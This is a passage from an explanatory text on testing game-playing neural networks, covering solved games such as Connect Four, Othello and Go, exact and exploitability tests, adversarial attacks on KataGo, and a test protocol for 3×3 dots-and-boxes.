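One remedy is to sample from stronger players. Chong and colleagues also tested against a biased sample of strategies that play better and are more likely to turn up in competition. Another option is to test against a few hand-written programs. These aren't a random sample, so a margin of error for the average result wouldn't apply to other opponents, and the researcher should report the result against each program separately.

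### Which games have solutions

In a solved game, a researcher can compare the network directly with perfect play, but how much they can compare depends on the kind of solution. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three kinds. In an ultra-weakly solved game, we know only the result of perfect play from the starting position. In a weakly solved game, we also know a strategy for achieving that result. In a strongly solved game, we know the result from every position that can arise, and a researcher needs this to judge any move the network might make.

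The four games that appear most often in the experiments above have solutions of different kinds.

**Dots-and-boxes.** Barker and Korf solved the board of 4×5 boxes in nine days and found that it is a tie (*Solving 4x5 Dots-And-Boxes*, 2011). It still appears to be the largest solved board. The usual board is 5×5, according to *Best play in Dots and Boxes endgames* (2018). A strong solution of the 3×3 board is easy to compute, because its 24 lines allow only $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, combinations of drawn and undrawn lines.

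**Connect Four.** Two researchers independently solved the standard board in 1988. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a table that lists every position as a win, draw or loss. The 89.6 GB table took 47 hours to compute on one processor core.

Takizawa weakly solved Othello on the full 8×8 board, showing that perfect play ends in a draw. The accompanying program never loses, so it can serve as a perfect opponent, but the solution doesn't include the value of every position. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) gives a fuller solution for the 6×6 board, covering positions that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays anything, but not those that arise only after both sides make mistakes.

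*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) completed the list of solved Go boards with at least two rows and up to 30 points. Black wins all 25 points on the 5×5 board and wins by 4 on the 5×6 board. The 6×6 board remains unsolved. These results are for the empty board, and any other position needs its own calculation. The result can also depend on the exact rules. On the 4×7 board, Black wins all 28 points under an older rule set, but wins by only 12 under positional superko, which forbids recreating any earlier board position. A researcher therefore has to train and test networks under the same rules as the solution.

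### Exact tests

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to test a network against every possible opponent. A program plays the network's chosen move on the network's turns and tries every legal move on the opponent's. If the network breaks ties at random, the program follows every tied move. It then counts the games the network loses.

The board-blind player from the earlier example, which won both of its training games, loses 30 of the 140 possible games in which it moves first. The repaired version loses 28. The test therefore distinguishes two networks that had the same fitness in training, and it lists the exact moves that beat each one.

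A network that never loses might still miss wins. To check for this, a researcher can look up every position the network might face and see whether its move is sound. A stricter test covers every position where a move is due, including those the network's own earlier moves would have avoided.

In larger games, the researcher can measure how often the network's move keeps the value of the position. Positions where every legal move does this should not count, since the network can't go wrong there. The researcher should also compare the network's rate with the rate for random moves in the same positions. If random moves would keep the value 70% of the time, a network that scores 75% has learned very little.

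Dots-and-boxes needs a slightly different rule for calculating values, because a player who completes a box moves again. Let $V(s)$ be the number of remaining boxes that the player about to move will win, minus the number the other player will win, if both play perfectly. If a move leads to position $s'$ and completes $k$ boxes, its worth is

$$\begin{cases} k + V(s') & \text{if } k > 0,\\ -V(s') & \text{if } k = 0. \end{cases}$$

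$V(s)$ is the value of the best legal move from position $s$, and it is zero when the board is full. A computer can work backwards from the full board to calculate $V$ for all 16.8 million positions.

This standard suits Weaver and Bossomaier's network, whose 24 inputs show the lines but not the score. Its moves can't depend on whether it is ahead, so the best it can do is win as many of the remaining boxes as possible. But the genetic algorithm rewarded wins regardless of margin, and a network may give up a box in a game it is sure to win. A separate count of the moves that changed the winner is therefore useful.

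A high rate of sound moves doesn't guarantee good results. If a network makes 12 decisions in a game and each has a 98% chance of being sound, it finishes without a mistake only about 78% of the time. Positions from the network's games against its training opponent would mostly test what it practised, so at least half of the test positions should come from games between other players.

Perfect play is also a limited standard because it treats all sound moves as equal. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) notes that many drawn positions in that game leave one player a single small mistake away from losing. A network that keeps choosing such positions would pass the test and still lose to people. An ultra-strong solution is designed to do better than the theoretical result against opponents who make mistakes.

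### Searching for a strategy that beats the network

The most demanding test is to freeze the network and look for the opponent that does best against it. This measures the network's exploitability.

On the 3×3 dots-and-boxes board, a researcher can calculate exactly how well the best possible opponent would do against the network. The network's move depends only on the lines, so a program can record its choice on all 16.8 million boards. The program then works backwards from the end of the game, using the recorded move on the network's turns and the best available move on the opponent's. To find out whether the opponent can win, and not just by how many boxes, the program must also track the score. There are at most about 336 million combinations of board, score and player to move, which an ordinary computer can handle.

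The calculation will probably find a way to beat the network, because almost any imperfect player that always makes the same move on the same board will lose to some sequence of replies. A yes-or-no result would then give a nearly perfect network the same mark as a terrible one. It is more informative to repeat the calculation from many random openings and count the games the network should have won but loses to the best opponent.

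Larger games need a trained attacker, like the network that exploited Solly at Liar's Poker. The attacker's win rate shows that the tested network is at least that exploitable, but if the attacker fails, a better one might still succeed. A negative result therefore means little unless the researcher reports how much training the attacker had and how many attempts it made.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes another search method, MADRID, which builds a varied collection of situations that a trained player handles badly. It works with any kind of player and doesn't require training an attacker.

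### A superhuman Go program with a losing weakness

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested KataGo by training an attacker against it. KataGo, which learned Go by self-play, was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker started with random weights, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search. The attacker learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

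The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker.

The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how much the program searches), which is a superhuman level. With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often didn't detect the danger until one move before losing the ring.

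Human amateurs can beat this attacker, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence that it exploits a specific weakness rather than simply being better at Go. The same check works for small networks. If an attacker beats the frozen network but loses to players that the network beats, it is exploiting a weakness in the network. If it beats those players too, it may just be a stronger player.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, shared KataGo's weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without help from a computer. A round-robin among these programs could have ranked them without revealing the weakness.

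KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a new version with modest search. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The table shows how well new or retrained attackers did against each.

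| Defence | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, which had used less than 5% as much computation as the defender, beat it 81% of the time. That attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, so the defence did help. Still, the results against the training attackers made the defender look much stronger than it was, as results against a fixed opponent do.

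Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may never explore positions that both sides misjudge. Their experiments ruled out one type of network as the cause but did not directly test the self-play explanation.

Some attacks defeat KataGo, but it still beats the best human players, which requires a great deal of general strategy. A winning attack therefore shows a weakness in a network's general strategy, but doesn't prove that the network learned only to exploit its training opponent. Good average results can't rule out such a weakness.

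### A protocol for 3×3 dots-and-boxes

The 3×3 board suits a full test because exact tests are practical on it and because simple programs with clearly different levels of skill already exist. The protocol below is for a network like Weaver and Bossomaier's.

The test compares three groups of networks. The first evolves against a fixed opponent, and the second evolves against varied or evolving opponents. The third is a board-blind baseline, which evolves against the same fixed opponent as the first but with all its inputs held at zero, to measure how much a network can achieve without information about the board. All three groups should play the same number of training games, and each should have at least 20 runs from different random seeds.

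The researcher needs separate sets of opponents for training, for choosing the best network from each run, and for the final test.

| Use | Opponents |
|---|---|
| Training the fixed-opponent group | Box completer with enough random moves that the starting population wins about half its games |
| Selection | Box completers that otherwise prefer outer lines or inner lines |
| Final test | Random player, third-side avoider, chain player, perfect player, and the best networks from other runs |

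Unlike the third-side avoider, the chain player has a strategy for long chains, which are rows of three or more boxes that a player can take one after another. UCLA's *Some Strategy For Dots and Boxes* explains that a player can take all but the last two boxes and leave those for the opponent, who then has to open the next chain. Barker and Korf note that when only one end of a chain is open, the best move is always either to do this or to take every box. A network that has learned to take every box will play badly against this opponent.

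If the researcher changes the mutation rate after seeing the final results, they have used the test opponents for selection, and the next version needs to be tested against new ones.

Games should start from random openings. Drawing four lines at random gives 10,626 possible openings, nine of which already contain a finished box and should be left out. Half of the rest can be used for training and selection and the other half for the final test. From each test opening, the network plays two games against each opponent, moving first after the opening in one game and second in the other. The average of the two games counts as one result. With 400 openings, the margin of error for each opponent is at most about five percentage points.

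The highest possible score against the perfect player is 50%. Each opening is a forced win for one side, so the network can win at most one game of each pair.

A test should compare training runs rather than individual games, because even thousands of games with one network can't show how the next run will turn out. If the win rates of 20 runs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their mean has a standard error of about 2.2 points, however many games each network plays. The report should give the result of every run, including the bad ones.

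The researcher should also run two exact tests. The first uses the table of position values to measure how often each network makes a sound move, both in positions from its own games and in positions from games between other players. The box completer and the random player should take the same test for comparison. The second test calculates the best response to each frozen network from every test opening.

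The researcher should decide before training how large a difference will count. The main patterns to look for in the fixed-opponent group are these:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Beats the training opponent, but does no better than the board-blind group against the test opponents | The network learned to exploit its opponent |
| Clearly beats the board-blind group's results against every test opponent and on both sides, and makes more sound moves than the box completer in unfamiliar positions | The network learned general strategy |
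| Improves against some test opponents only | The network learned some general skills, and its sound and unsound moves should show which |
| Meets the standard for general strategy, but loses many winnable games to its best response | The network learned general strategy with serious holes |
| Barely improves against the training opponent | Training failed, so the question remains open |

To tell whether the fixed opponent caused poor results against the test opponents, the researcher also needs the group trained against varied opponents. If the varied group does worse against the box completer but better against the test opponents, as in the comparison of the two Othello hybrids, the fixed opponent probably caused the networks to specialise. If the varied group does better against both, as the self-play networks did in Big 2, the networks trained on the fixed opponent have learned less overall,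 perhaps because the opponent was a poor match in strength or their games had too little variety.
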